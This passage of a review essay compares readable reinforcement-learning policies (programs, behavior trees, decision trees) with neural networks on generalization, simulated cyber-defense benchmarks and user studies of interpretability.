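| Runs that solved all 100 training cases | 2 | 6 |
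| Runs that solved all 100 tighter cases | 2 | 0 |

These results look very different from the perfect score of 2020. One reason may be that Inala and colleagues ran each method five times and reported only the run that did best in training. If 2 in 30 runs produce a perfect state machine, the chance of getting at least one in five runs is

1 − (28/30)⁵ ≈ 29%

A method that usually fails can therefore look perfect fairly often when researchers report its best run. The rest of the difference could come from the settings of the two experiments.

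The averages for tighter spaces are nearly equal, but I would not treat the two forms as equivalent here.

 

Two of the 30 state machines solved every case in both the training spaces and the tighter ones. A developer could have identified them from their training results alone. Six networks also had perfect training results, but none solved all the tighter cases. A training result that predicts later behavior is very useful to someone who has to approve a policy before deployment, although two state machines are a small sample.

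The 2025 version of the study concluded that programs generalized slightly better in parking. According to the 2026 version's summary, however, networks can "match or exceed" programs across the three domains once their training is adjusted.

### Whether a good policy exists and whether training finds it

The original comparisons thus changed up to three things besides the form of the policy: the inputs it received, how strongly training pushed it toward the highest reward, and the complexity of the network. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* attributes generalization to two conditions rather than to the policy's form: the class being searched must contain a policy that generalizes, and the search must be able to find it.

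In TORCS and Karel, both the small languages and the networks could express policies that generalize, and the changes to training helped the networks find them. With Cedrata, good behavior trees existed but the search missed them, so a readable form that can express a good policy doesn't guarantee that the search will find it.

This account also implies that programs should have a real advantage when a task requires a computation that is easy to write as code but hard to learn as weights. Parking isn't clearly such a task. Rajabpour and colleagues note that even a decision tree could carry out the back-and-forth maneuver if it received the last action as an input, because the car's repeated interaction with its surroundings supplies the loop.

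### A maze without walls to follow

To find a task that does qualify, Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with corridors two cells wide. The agent doesn't always have a wall beside it, so following the right-hand wall no longer works. It has to remember where it has been, and a program needs a data structure such as a stack or a queue to do that. Networks with memory can represent these structures in theory but have trouble learning them.

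A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, was trained on mazes of 20 by 20 cells. Over 30 runs, it scored an average of 0.09 on those mazes and 0.11 on mazes of 100 by 100. FunSearch uses a language model to repeatedly propose new versions of a program and builds on those that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced a program that scored 1.00 at both sizes.

The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. It lists all cells one step from the agent, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, so it always returns a shortest path, whatever the size of the maze. An inspector can check this because the program is ordinary code, and can also find a harmless bug. The line that should mark the starting cell as visited stores its row and column as two separate numbers, so the search examines that cell twice.

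The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the scores, partly because the program's result comes from a single run of FunSearch. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which an agent walking through an unknown maze can't do. The program avoids this problem by reading the complete map and the goal's position, then planning the whole route before the agent moves. The instructions to the language model explained how to access the map and the goal's position. If the network had only the local view that the task was designed around, it had to explore, and the two policies differed in their inputs. This is one of the confounds that Rajabpour and colleagues had found in earlier work.

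The language model had also almost certainly seen breadth-first search many times in its training data, so the program search didn't have to discover the algorithm from rewards, as the network did. The program is no less useful for that, but a fairer test would give both policies the map, or require the program to explore with local perceptions and its own memory.

### Tests from 2026

Other recent work supports the view that networks can cope with new conditions if their training prepares them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a single neural policy for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that drove reliably when tested on 100 vehicles it had never driven. The policy isn't told which vehicle it has and adapts from recent experience. The study tested new cars rather than new tracks, so it doesn't directly repeat the TORCS experiment, but it does show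 that neural drivers don't inherently crash in unfamiliar conditions.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that when a policy's inputs are restricted, the function that removes unnecessary information may itself fail on observations it has never encountered. This problem doesn't arise in Karel because the simulator always reports correctly whether the next cell is clear. A physical robot would need a vision system to determine this, and errors in that system would affect a program as much as a network.

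The same issue affects comparisons on video games. *Code to Control* (2026) examines whether programs remain effective when a game's dynamics change. A language model writes the structure of each program, and in continuous control tasks, numerical optimization sets its parameters. For Atari games, separate software converts each image into a list of objects with their positions and velocities. A difference in robustness can be credited to the program only if the network it is compared with receives the same list.

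In robot manipulation, programs have recently done better than strong networks even without a prepared list of objects or depth measurements. *Pixel Code Policy* (2026) compares programs with neural policies on 50 tasks, with 50 expert demonstrations for each. The programs succeeded in 78.24% of attempts on average, and the best neural policy, π₀.₅, in 70.66%. The programs were better on 28 tasks, tied on four and worse on 18. They ranked colored blocks correctly every time, compared with 72% for π₀.₅, but opened a laptop in only 81% of attempts, compared with 93% for π₀.₅.

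The objects' positions and the scene layout varied considerably, so the programs couldn't simply replay a demonstration. They also behaved in ways that went beyond the demonstrated sequences, without changes to their code. But the programs and the networks came from very different learning processes, and the overall lead could reflect how much each process can learn from 50 demonstrations. To test the effect of the policy's form, researchers would have to give both kinds of policy the same inputs and comparable tuning, then report every training run.

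## Defending a simulated computer network with a learned behavior tree

*Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that combines a readable policy with neural ones to defend a simulated computer network. Genetic programming found a behavior tree that organizes the defense, and neural networks inside the tree make most of the decisions. The team calls this an evolving behavior tree, although the tree stops changing before the agent is deployed. The team reports that the agent handles a changing attacker better than an earlier competition winner did, and that people can use its structure to understand what it is doing.

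### CAGE Challenge 2

The test scenario comes from a competition run by TTCP, a defense research partnership of five English-speaking countries. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page, the second challenge ran from April to July 2022 and was won by team CardiffUni. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) described that challenge as the most popular benchmark for learned network defense.

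The scenario runs in CybORG, a simulator in which an attacker and a defender each choose one action per time step. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a factory network of 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet has five user computers. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The third has three operational computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to function. The attacker tries to reach and disrupt the operational server. It starts with full control of one user computer, and the defender can't remove it from that machine.

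The defender receives four bits of information per machine, or 52 in all. They indicate whether someone has scanned or attacked the machine and how much access the attacker seems to have. It can respond with these actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sleep | Does nothing |
| Monitor | Scans the whole network for suspicious activity |
| Analyze | Examines one machine in detail |
| Decoy (eight types) | Sets up a fake service that delays the attacker and triggers an alert |
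| Remove | Expels an attacker that has only ordinary user access |
| Restore | Resets a machine to a clean state, even if the attacker fully controls it |

All but Sleep and Monitor need a target, so there are 11 × 13 + 2 = 145 possible actions. At each step, the defender's reward is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − u − 10d

where *h* is the number of ordinary computers the attacker fully controls, including the one it started on, and *s* is the number of servers it controls. *u* is 1 if the defender uses Restore, and *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. If the attacker has taken two more computers and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the step costs 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. A perfect score is zero. Restoring a machine costs as much as leaving a server in the attacker's hands for one step, or an ordinary computer for ten, so a good defender has to choose its targets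 carefully.

Two scripted attackers test the defender. B-line starts with the layout of the network and heads straight for the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third, inactive attacker tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone.

The strongest entries generally contained several networks, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that chose between them. The entry that did best against Meander averaged about −16.6 against it and −13.8 against B-line over 100 steps. The only entry without a neural network, which searched through possible future moves, scored lowest and was too slow to finish the evaluation. The organizers also provided a simple rule-based baseline that used only Restore, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that an ordinary neural policy clearly beat it. The competition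 therefore didn't include a serious readable alternative to the networks.

### Evolving the tree in a firefighting game

CybORG is slow to run, so Potteiger and colleagues evolved their tree in a simpler game, Cyber-Firefighter. Each game takes place on a random connected graph of 10 nodes. A fire starts at one node, and any unprotected node next to a fully burning one becomes fully burning after four time steps. The firefighter can't see the fire at first. It can place a drone, which reveals one node, or activate a drone, which reveals the nodes around it. It can also protect a visible node that isn't yet fully burning by putting retardant on it. These actions represent decoys, analysis, and the removal of an attacker.

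Genetic programming built the trees from sequences, fallbacks, five actions and four conditions. The fitness of a tree *x* was

F(x) = c_v·|I| − c_l·|x| − c_f·Σₜ Bₜ

Here |I| is the number of graph nodes the firefighter can see, |x| is the number of nodes in the behavior tree, and Bₜ is the number of graph nodes burning fully at time *t*. The constants c_v, c_l and c_f weight the three terms. The middle term discourages unnecessarily large trees. The last term is summed over time, so a graph node that catches fire early adds a larger penalty than one that catches fire late.

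Each of five runs started with 16 trees and a simple handmade tree that only selected a strategy. The handmade tree stayed in every generation, and the search favored it as a parent. After 200 generations, the best evolved tree had a fitness of −19.45, the same as a tree that an expert had built by hand. The paper doesn't give the values of the three constants, so the number means little beyond this tie. In outline, the evolved tree looks like this:

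```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Keep the current strategy?
│   └── Select a strategy
├── Choose a type of action
└── Carry out that type of action
    (analyze, deploy a decoy, or mitigate)
```

The last entry stands for five children of the root, whose conditions ensure that only the chosen type of action runs. The tree is a routine for making decisions and contains no knowledge of when a decoy is better than a reset or which server matters most, so the same tree can fight fires and defend computers. Evolution had little left to discover, since the designers had already supplied the steps and their conditions. Potteiger and colleagues didn't try the expert's tree or the simple starting tree in CybORG, so it is unclear whether higher fitness in the firefighting game leads to a better defense.

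### Three networks inside the tree

To use the tree in CybORG, the team filled its leaves with learned components. Two networks choose the defensive actions. The team trained each network by reinforcement learning against one of the scripted attackers, for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Each has a single hidden layer of 64 units and chooses among 52 actions that the team considered meaningful, out of 145. A fixed rule selects the type of decoy that suits the machine.

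The third network uses the last five observations to predict which attacker is present. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, with two layers of 100 units. The defender never observes the attacker's identity directly, so the simulator provided the correct labels for training. When the LSTM's prediction changes, the tree switches to the other action network.

The behavior tree fits on an index card, while an LSTM of this size with 52 inputs per observation has about 140,000 weights. Each action network adds several thousand more.

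### What the 39% gain measures

Against B-line and Meander, the agent scored slightly worse on average than CardiffUni's winning entry. Potteiger and colleagues suggest that running the tree causes a small overhead, but this seems unlikely to lower the score because the simulator waits for both sides to choose their actions. Differences in how the two teams trained their networks are a more plausible cause.

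The team then introduced an attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. Over 1,000 episodes, the average scores were:

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which never changes its first choice | −32.03 |
| Behavior tree with the LSTM | −19.56 |
| Behavior tree told exactly when the attacker changes | −17.84 |

The tree with the LSTM lost 39% fewer points than CardiffUni's entry and achieved about 88% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the change. The gain of 12.47 points is worth slightly more than preventing one disruption of the operational server per episode.

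The experiment shows that it helps to notice when the attacker changes. It doesn't show that the tree helps, because CardiffUni's entry identifies the attacker in the first few steps and then keeps the same network for the whole episode. It had no way to switch. The missing comparison is a defender with the same three networks and no tree, which would need only a line or two of ordinary code:

```
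if the LSTM's answer is B-line:  run the B-line network
else:                            run the Meander network
```

This program would probably score about the same as the tree, since the tree also just passes control to the selected network.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes an earlier defender, the winner of the first CAGE Challenge, in which a controller network chose at every step between two specialists, one for each attacker (B-line and Meander). Against B-line, the Meander specialist scored −38.52, much worse than the B-line specialist's −10.80. The controller averaged −8.43 over both attackers, almost the same as the −8.41 with perfect choices. But the attacker never changed during an episode, so the study doesn't show how well the controller would have handled such a change.

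### A one-sentence rule that identifies the attacker

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, a later study of CAGE Challenge 2, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the controller network with something much simpler. They recorded the first moves of both attackers, drew them as diagrams, and used these to derive a rule: if the attacker scans two different machines within the first four steps, it is Meander; otherwise, it is treated as B-line. They also trained a bandit, a simple learner that records which answer has worked best for each sequence of four observations.

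| Controller | Identifies B-line | Identifies Meander | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, at every step | 30.3% | 42.9% | −13.14 | −21.21 |
| Bandit, once at step 4 | 100% | 100% | −13.00 | −17.56 |
| Written rule, once at step 4 | 100% | 100% | −13.06 | −17.32 |

All three controllers chose between the same two specialists and were scored over 100 steps. The written rule, which a person can check in a few seconds, did as well as the bandit and better than the neural controller. This comparison is stronger evidence for using a readable component than the 39% gain, because only the controller changed.

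The table also gives a reason to distrust labels. The neural controller usually failed to identify the attacker, so an operator who saw "Meander specialist active" could not have concluded that Meander was attacking. Even so, the controller's score against B-line was nearly as good as the others'.

However, the rule has a narrow use. It decides only once, so it would miss a later switch, as CardiffUni's entry does. It also relies on two scripts that the researchers could study in advance, and a real attacker would follow neither.

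### What an operator can see

Potteiger and colleagues call their agent explainable because PyTrees, the library that runs the behavior tree, can draw the tree and mark its active nodes. This display lets an operator see when the agent changes strategy, deploys a decoy, or moves from analysis to mitigation. The team didn't test the display on operators, so we don't know whether it would help them predict the agent's actions or catch its mistakes.

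Suppose the display shows that the agent has switched to its B-line strategy and is mitigating, and the agent then restores an enterprise server that people are using. The operator would want to know why the LSTM's output changed, and why the network selected this server and Restore instead of Remove. The display can't show these reasons, because they depend on the networks' weights. It also adds little to an ordinary log of the agent's actions. Each action belongs to only one type, so anyone who reads "Restore" already knows that the agent is mitigating. The display does add the choice of strategy, but the two-line program above could record that too.

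Knowing which types of action an agent takes can leave much of its strategy unknown. Kiely and colleagues compared how often the competition entries used each type. The top three entries had similar scores, but one relied on analysis and removal and the other two on decoys. The entry that relied on analysis and removal seemed to have a very similar strategy to a lower-ranked entry, but Kiely and colleagues could not conclude that the strategies were similar without knowing the situations in which the agents acted.

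Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied two neural agents submitted to the challenge. Simplifying the states and actions and tracking important events helped them interpret the agents' successes and failures without a behavior tree.

The networks themselves can also be studied. Foley and colleagues hid some of the inputs and measured the change in score. The Meander specialist's average score fell from about −18 to −781 without the bits that describe the attacker's access, and to about −45 without the bits that describe scanning. This suggests that the network responds to signs of intrusion and doesn't merely exploit a quirk of the scoring. But an average over many episodes doesn't explain why the network restored a particular server.

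The tree is more useful as a place to add restrictions. An engineer can put a condition in front of a leaf, or limit the actions the leaf can take, without understanding the network inside it. The handwritten collision-avoidance branch on the frisbee-pushing robots worked this way. A condition guarantees only what it checks. For example, it could prevent the agent from restoring a server that shows no sign of compromise, but the network would still decide which suspicious servers to restore.

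### A monitor for unfamiliar situations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024), from the same group, uses this approach to detect situations that were absent from the networks' training. The group ran its agent for 10,000 episodes against each scripted attacker and recorded every transition (an observation, the defender's action and the next observation). This took about 27 hours and produced a million transitions per attacker.

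At run time, a monitor looks up the latest transition in these records. If the transition's probability is at or below a threshold ρ, the monitor classifies the situation as unfamiliar. The monitor, which the researchers call a probabilistic neural network, works much like a table of past events. With ρ = 0, the setting they chose, it checks whether the transition has occurred before. A person could verify any alarm by searching the records, which makes the monitor easier to audit than the networks it monitors.

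The number of false alarms was very sensitive to the threshold ρ. At ρ = 0, the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 episodes against Meander and in one of 1,000 against B-line, both known attackers. At ρ = 0.00001, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 episodes against Meander and in 782 against B-line. Setting ρ to 0 avoids most false alarms, but the monitor then also accepts a transition that occurred only once in a million.

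In the extended tree, an alarm triggers a new leaf that restores the affected machine. When the attacker changed from Meander to B-line, the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. The tree restored the machine and then switched neural networks, and each episode had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without the new leaf, the agent still switched but kept running into unfamiliar situations, because the second neural network had never trained on a computer network in that condition. This qualifies the 2024 result, since choosing the right specialist may not be enough if the previous one has left the computer network in a state unfamiliar to it.

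To imitate an unknown attacker, the researchers removed everything the agent had learned about B-line. The monitor still detected the change, but many more transitions were unfamiliar, and the agent had no suitable network to switch to. The researchers' stated aim is to hand such cases to human experts, but the leaf they added restores a machine automatically. Restoring a machine loses points and interrupts users. The comparison measures unfamiliar transitions rather than average scores, so it doesn't show whether the benefits of the automatic response outweigh these drawbacks.

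The monitor doesn't depend on the tree either. Samaddar and colleagues note that it can work with any reinforcement learning agent that has discrete observations and actions. The tree just makes it easy to see where the monitor can interrupt the agent.

### Inferring what the attacker did

An operator may also want to know what the attacker is doing, which the defender can't observe. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) added leaves that infer the attacker's last action from two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them.

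Training had three stages. First, one network compressed each change in the observations into a short code for the hidden action, and a second was trained to predict the new observation from that code, so the code had to contain information about what the attacker had done. Then a third network learned to produce the codes on its own. Finally, a fourth learned to translate the codes into named actions and targets, using correct answers from the simulator.

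| Attacker | Correct, including the machine | Correct, including the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Meander | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| Meander, then B-line | 83.83% | 95.85% |

The subnet is easier to infer because the attackers choose machines partly at random. An operator could therefore rely on these leaves to tell which part of the network is under attack, but against Meander they would indicate the wrong action or machine more than a fifth of the time. If the agent has no model of the current attacker, another new leaf records the transitions for later analysis.

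The inferred actions help to locate weak points in the defense. In 100 episodes of 100 steps each, the attacker had full control of some machine in 82 steps under Meander, 903 under B-line and 724 when it switched between them. The defender doesn't yet use the inferences to choose its actions, and Samaddar and colleagues leave that to future work. The inferences also make the readable tree depend on more neural networks. The new leaves have clear names, but each answer comes from two networks that an operator can't follow, and a wrong answer would look the same as a right one on the display.

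Neither extension has been tested outside the simulator. CybORG also has an emulator that runs virtual machines, but in 2026 the group still listed realistic emulation as future work. So the reality gap that affected the robots could also affect this agent.

### Adapting to new attacker abilities

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), the most recent of these studies, examines how a defender can adjust when attackers gain abilities that didn't exist during its training. It considers attackers that flood services with traffic and attackers that break in with less chance of detection. The behavior tree, which was part of the defender in earlier work, here provides rewards for training a simulated attacker. The defender then trains against that attacker as well as against B-line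 and Meander.

The defender was KEEP, a neural policy that represents the computer network as a graph. Its average scores changed as follows:

| New attacker abilities | Learned attacker, before adapting | Learned attacker, after adapting | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
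| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Before adapting, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander, so adapting made it slightly worse against the old attackers and far better against the new ones. The evaluation used the same learned attackers that KEEP had adapted to and did not include a new attacker trained against the adapted defender. As with the game-playing agents, good results against training opponents may not carry over to new ones.

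This part left out CardiffUni's entry because its handwritten rule for choosing between networks didn't fit the training method. The study did not test the 2024 evolved behavior tree at all. It therefore provides evidence that a neural defender can adapt, but not that a readable one can.

### Graph networks and written rules

KEEP comes from King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An ordinary neural network receives the machines as a fixed list, and King and colleagues point out that changing their order can make such a policy perform no better than random choice. A graph network treats each machine as a node, and every layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbors. The same function then scores the possible actions for every machine, so the policy doesn't depend on their order and can handle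 additional machines without retraining. As in the grid worlds, restricting what a neural network can express helps it cope with new conditions.

This makes the policy more general, but not easier to read. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025) describes the actions of its own graph-based defender as interpretable because the inputs are concrete properties of the machines, such as open ports and connections. Meaningful inputs help, as they did with the DelFly, but the DelFly's engineers could also see how each input affected the steering. In this defender, the inputs pass through layers of weights, which makes their effect on its actions harder to see.

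In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of defenders protects a larger network for 500 steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) directly compares learned defenders on this task with simple rules written as a control. When rerun, the two main learned defenders scored −191.34 (KEEP) and −131.34 (H-MARL Expert, which uses a hierarchy of policies). By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rules' recovery actions were correct, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and the rules recovered more, but they scored 333 points worse.

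Almost all of this difference came from a detail of the simulator. An action in CAGE 4 can take several steps. CybORG ignores any order sent to a defender that is still busy, but still deducts one point if the order is a Restore. The software around both learned defenders checks whether a defender is busy, but the observations described in the official documentation don't include this. When Rice and colleagues held the rules' orders until the defender was free, they could no longer establish a difference between the rules and KEEP.

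Simple rules may therefore be competitive with a strong graph network on this task, though H-MARL Expert remains well ahead of KEEP. The result also shows a limit of reading a policy, since someone could have understood every rule and still not known why the score was so poor. The cause was how the simulator handled the orders.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make a graph network's policy readable by training a decision tree to imitate it. The tree's tests referred to particular machines, such as whether server 3 is compromised, while the network applies one general policy to any machine. The tree therefore couldn't fully represent the network's policy, and it would have no tests for a machine added later. The researchers suggest inductive logic programming, the method used to learn chess tactics from beginners'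 games, because its rules can refer to "any server connected to a compromised computer".

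## Decision trees and lists trained directly, and tests of whether people can use them

A decision tree can also learn a task directly from rewards, without imitating a network. Its yes-or-no tests make gradient training difficult, as if-statements do in a program. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a smooth version of a tree and then converted it into an ordinary one. They also asked people to use the resulting policies, so their study provides evidence about both the drawbacks of a readable tree and its value to readers.

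### Soft splits and hard splits

An ordinary node compares one input with a cut-off and passes control to one of two branches. In a differentiable decision tree, a design from 1999 that Silva and colleagues brought to reinforcement learning, each node weighs all the inputs and uses both branches at once. The share that goes to the "true" branch is

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

where x is the list of inputs, β contains a weight for each of them, φ is the cut-off and α sets how steeply the share rises from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. The policy averages the leaves, and a leaf counts in proportion to the product of the shares along the path to it. Training can adjust all of these numbers by gradient.

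Hardening turns the result into an ordinary tree. Each node keeps only the input with the largest weight, divides the cut-off by that weight, and makes a yes-or-no decision. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Suppose a node for CartPole has a weight of 3 for the pole's angle and 2 for its angular velocity, with φ = 0.3 and α = 4. Its "true" leaf pushes the cart right with probability 0.9, and its "false" leaf does so with probability 0.2. The pole is leaning slightly right (angle 0.05) and falling quickly that way (angular velocity 0.5). The soft node calculates 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.85, which gives μ ≈ 0.97. The policy therefore pushes right, the correct action here, with probability 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2 ≈ 0.88.

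Hardening drops the angular velocity and leaves the test "is the angle above 0.3/3 = 0.1?". The angle is 0.05, so the hard tree goes to the "false" leaf and always pushes left. The soft policy's rewards depended partly on using the angular velocity, and training never tested the hard tree, which ignores it.

Silva and colleagues recommend training soft trees with policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, rather than Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. In a chain of four states where the best cut-off is 2.5, they found that Q-learning's updates could stop at five cut-offs, only one of which was right, while policy gradient's could stop only at about 2.465.

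### The price of hardening

Silva and colleagues tested trees and decision lists on four tasks: CartPole; Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land; a wildfire task, in which two drones follow two spreading fires; and a small StarCraft II task, in which three units hunt enemies for three minutes. The table gives average rewards for the best version of each policy.

| Policy | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft |
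|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Hardened tree | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Hardened list | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |

The tree lost almost nothing in CartPole and little in the wildfire task, where it still beat the network by a wide margin. In Lunar Lander, both readable forms went from a positive score to a clearly negative one. The list lost nearly everything in StarCraft, although its soft version had been the best policy. These differences probably depend on how well a policy can do by checking one input at a time. A sensible policy can do this in the wildfire task, where the inputs are distances to the fires and flags for the closer fire, but a lander's best move depends on its position, speed and angle together.

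The networks were weak baselines. The best one in CartPole and Lunar Lander had no hidden layer, and the wildfire network had eight layers, with hidden layers only six units wide. Later studies trained networks that scored 241 and 283 in Lunar Lander, compared with 87.7 here. The results show that soft trees can learn these tasks, but not that they match a well-trained network.

A reader can see that the hardened wildfire tree never sends the drone south or east. This works in the simulation because the fires always spread from southeast to northwest, but the reader can also see that the drone would lose a fire that spread the other way. Many rules in the Lunar Lander list can never apply because earlier rules cover every case, much like the idle branches in evolved trees.

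### Training the tree that people will read

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids the conversion by using a hard tree throughout training. When the agent acts, each node selects one input and rounds its share to 0 or 1. SYMPOL calculates the gradient as if the node had passed on the unrounded share. This makes the gradient approximate, but the agent earns every reward with the kind of tree that people will later read.

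Such training is unstable because a change near the root can send many observations down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the final policy.

Marton and colleagues measured conversion loss by comparing the policy as trained with the policy as finally used. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, and counted values above 0.8 as large. The loss was 3.1 for hardened soft trees, between 2.5 and 3.4 for trees that imitated a network, and almost zero (−0.02) for SYMPOL.

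A tree can avoid conversion loss and still perform badly. In Lunar Lander, SYMPOL scored −57 on average, better than the −221 of a hardened soft tree but far below the network's 241. On a task with a swinging pendulum, it scored −323, compared with −1,343 for the hardened tree and −191 for the network. It did best in small grid worlds, where most questions have a yes-or-no answer. In one with a gap in a wall of lava, it beat the network by 0.953 to 0.760. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that the method requires no change to the learning algorithm, so it should work with any gradient-based one.

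DiPRL, from 2026, addresses the same problem for programs by narrowing its blend gradually, whereas the older π-PRL extracts one program abruptly. Hu and colleagues compared the two on several tasks, including a simple grid task with a key and a door, a running robot that has to clear hurdles, and a four-legged robot in a maze.

| Task | π-PRL, blend | π-PRL, extracted program | π-PRL, retrained program | DiPRL program | Neural network |
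|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |

DiPRL's programs were the best readable policies on all three tasks. In the maze, however, the unreadable blend scored higher than the DiPRL program. The networks' scores on the two robot tasks are a weak basis for comparison, because the standard algorithm used to train them is known to perform poorly on those tasks. Each average comes from only three runs, and scores often varied widely between runs.

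In Lunar Lander, DiPRL scored 260, close to the network's 283 and far above SYMPOL's −57. Neither method loses much in conversion, so the gap between them probably comes largely from the conditions they allow. A SYMPOL node tests one input, while a DiPRL condition tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different training settings. If this explanation is right, DiPRL scores higher because it gives up some of the readability of single-input tests.

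### Readers of trees, lists, programs and text

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about CartPole. Each participant received a hardened tree, a hardened list and a simplified network, and worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow". Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and worked significantly faster with them. The study reports ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, so we don't know whether the faster answers were also right.

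The network in the questionnaire was easier to use than the real one, because Silva and colleagues had replaced its weights with simple values. When they showed participants the real network afterwards, the participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

Yet the real network had no hidden layer. With two actions, such a network compares two weighted sums, which is the same as checking whether a single weighted sum is above zero. DiPRL's one-line program for CartPole is that kind of check. A policy may therefore look simple as a line of code even if it looks impossible to follow as a diagram of weights, so the ratings may partly reflect how the researchers presented each policy.

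Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, did measure correct answers, with 231 participants recruited online. The participants first watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. They then watched four short clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with a description of the policy, which each participant received in one of four formats:

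- a decision tree
- a text in ordinary language
- a simplified text with shorter wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The main score measures how much the description helped:

score = Σ c₂δ₂ − Σ c₁δ₁

Here δ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The subscript 1 marks answers given without the description, and 2 marks answers given with it. The score can range from −8 to 8, and confident mistakes are penalized more than hesitant ones.

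Trees helped most overall. By the study's estimates, people with a tree answered 1.26 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and 1.14 more than people with the ordinary text. On the main score, trees were 2.5 points ahead of the simplified text, and programs were 1.4 points ahead of it.

Participants, however, rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one called it "functionally useless". Those with little programming experience also scored better on prediction with the simplified text than with a tree or a program. This matters for oversight because a nurse or traffic engineer who reviews a policy may know the field well but have never written code. Tambwekar and colleagues can generate text from a tree by filling in a template, so a reviewer could have both.

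In a side result, participants who saw the car reach the finish line at the end of the first video reported a significantly better attitude toward the system than those who saw it crash, although the same policy was driving in both cases.

The tree in this study had at most 15 nodes. It came from a collection that other online participants had written by hand, so the study doesn't test whether people can predict what a trained tree will do. A trained tree may have odd cut-offs and useless branches that nobody would write, and these could make it harder to follow.

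### What engineers report about behavior trees

There seem to be no similar prediction tests for behavior trees, but there is evidence from people who work with them. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) used both forms to control a robot that moves around and handles objects, and included readability among its criteria. The robot behaved the same way with either form, but the behavior tree became easier to maintain than the state machine as the task grew more complex.

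For *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) spent three months helping a team at an automotive company adopt behavior trees, then surveyed 34 robotics practitioners. In the survey, 79% agreed that behavior trees help people read a robot's decision logic, and 3% disagreed. Asked about their own projects, 72% reported that the trees had improved understanding, 17% saw no clear effect and 10% said understanding had worsened. The negative answers came partly from people who compared the trees with state machines or had to introduce them to a new audience.

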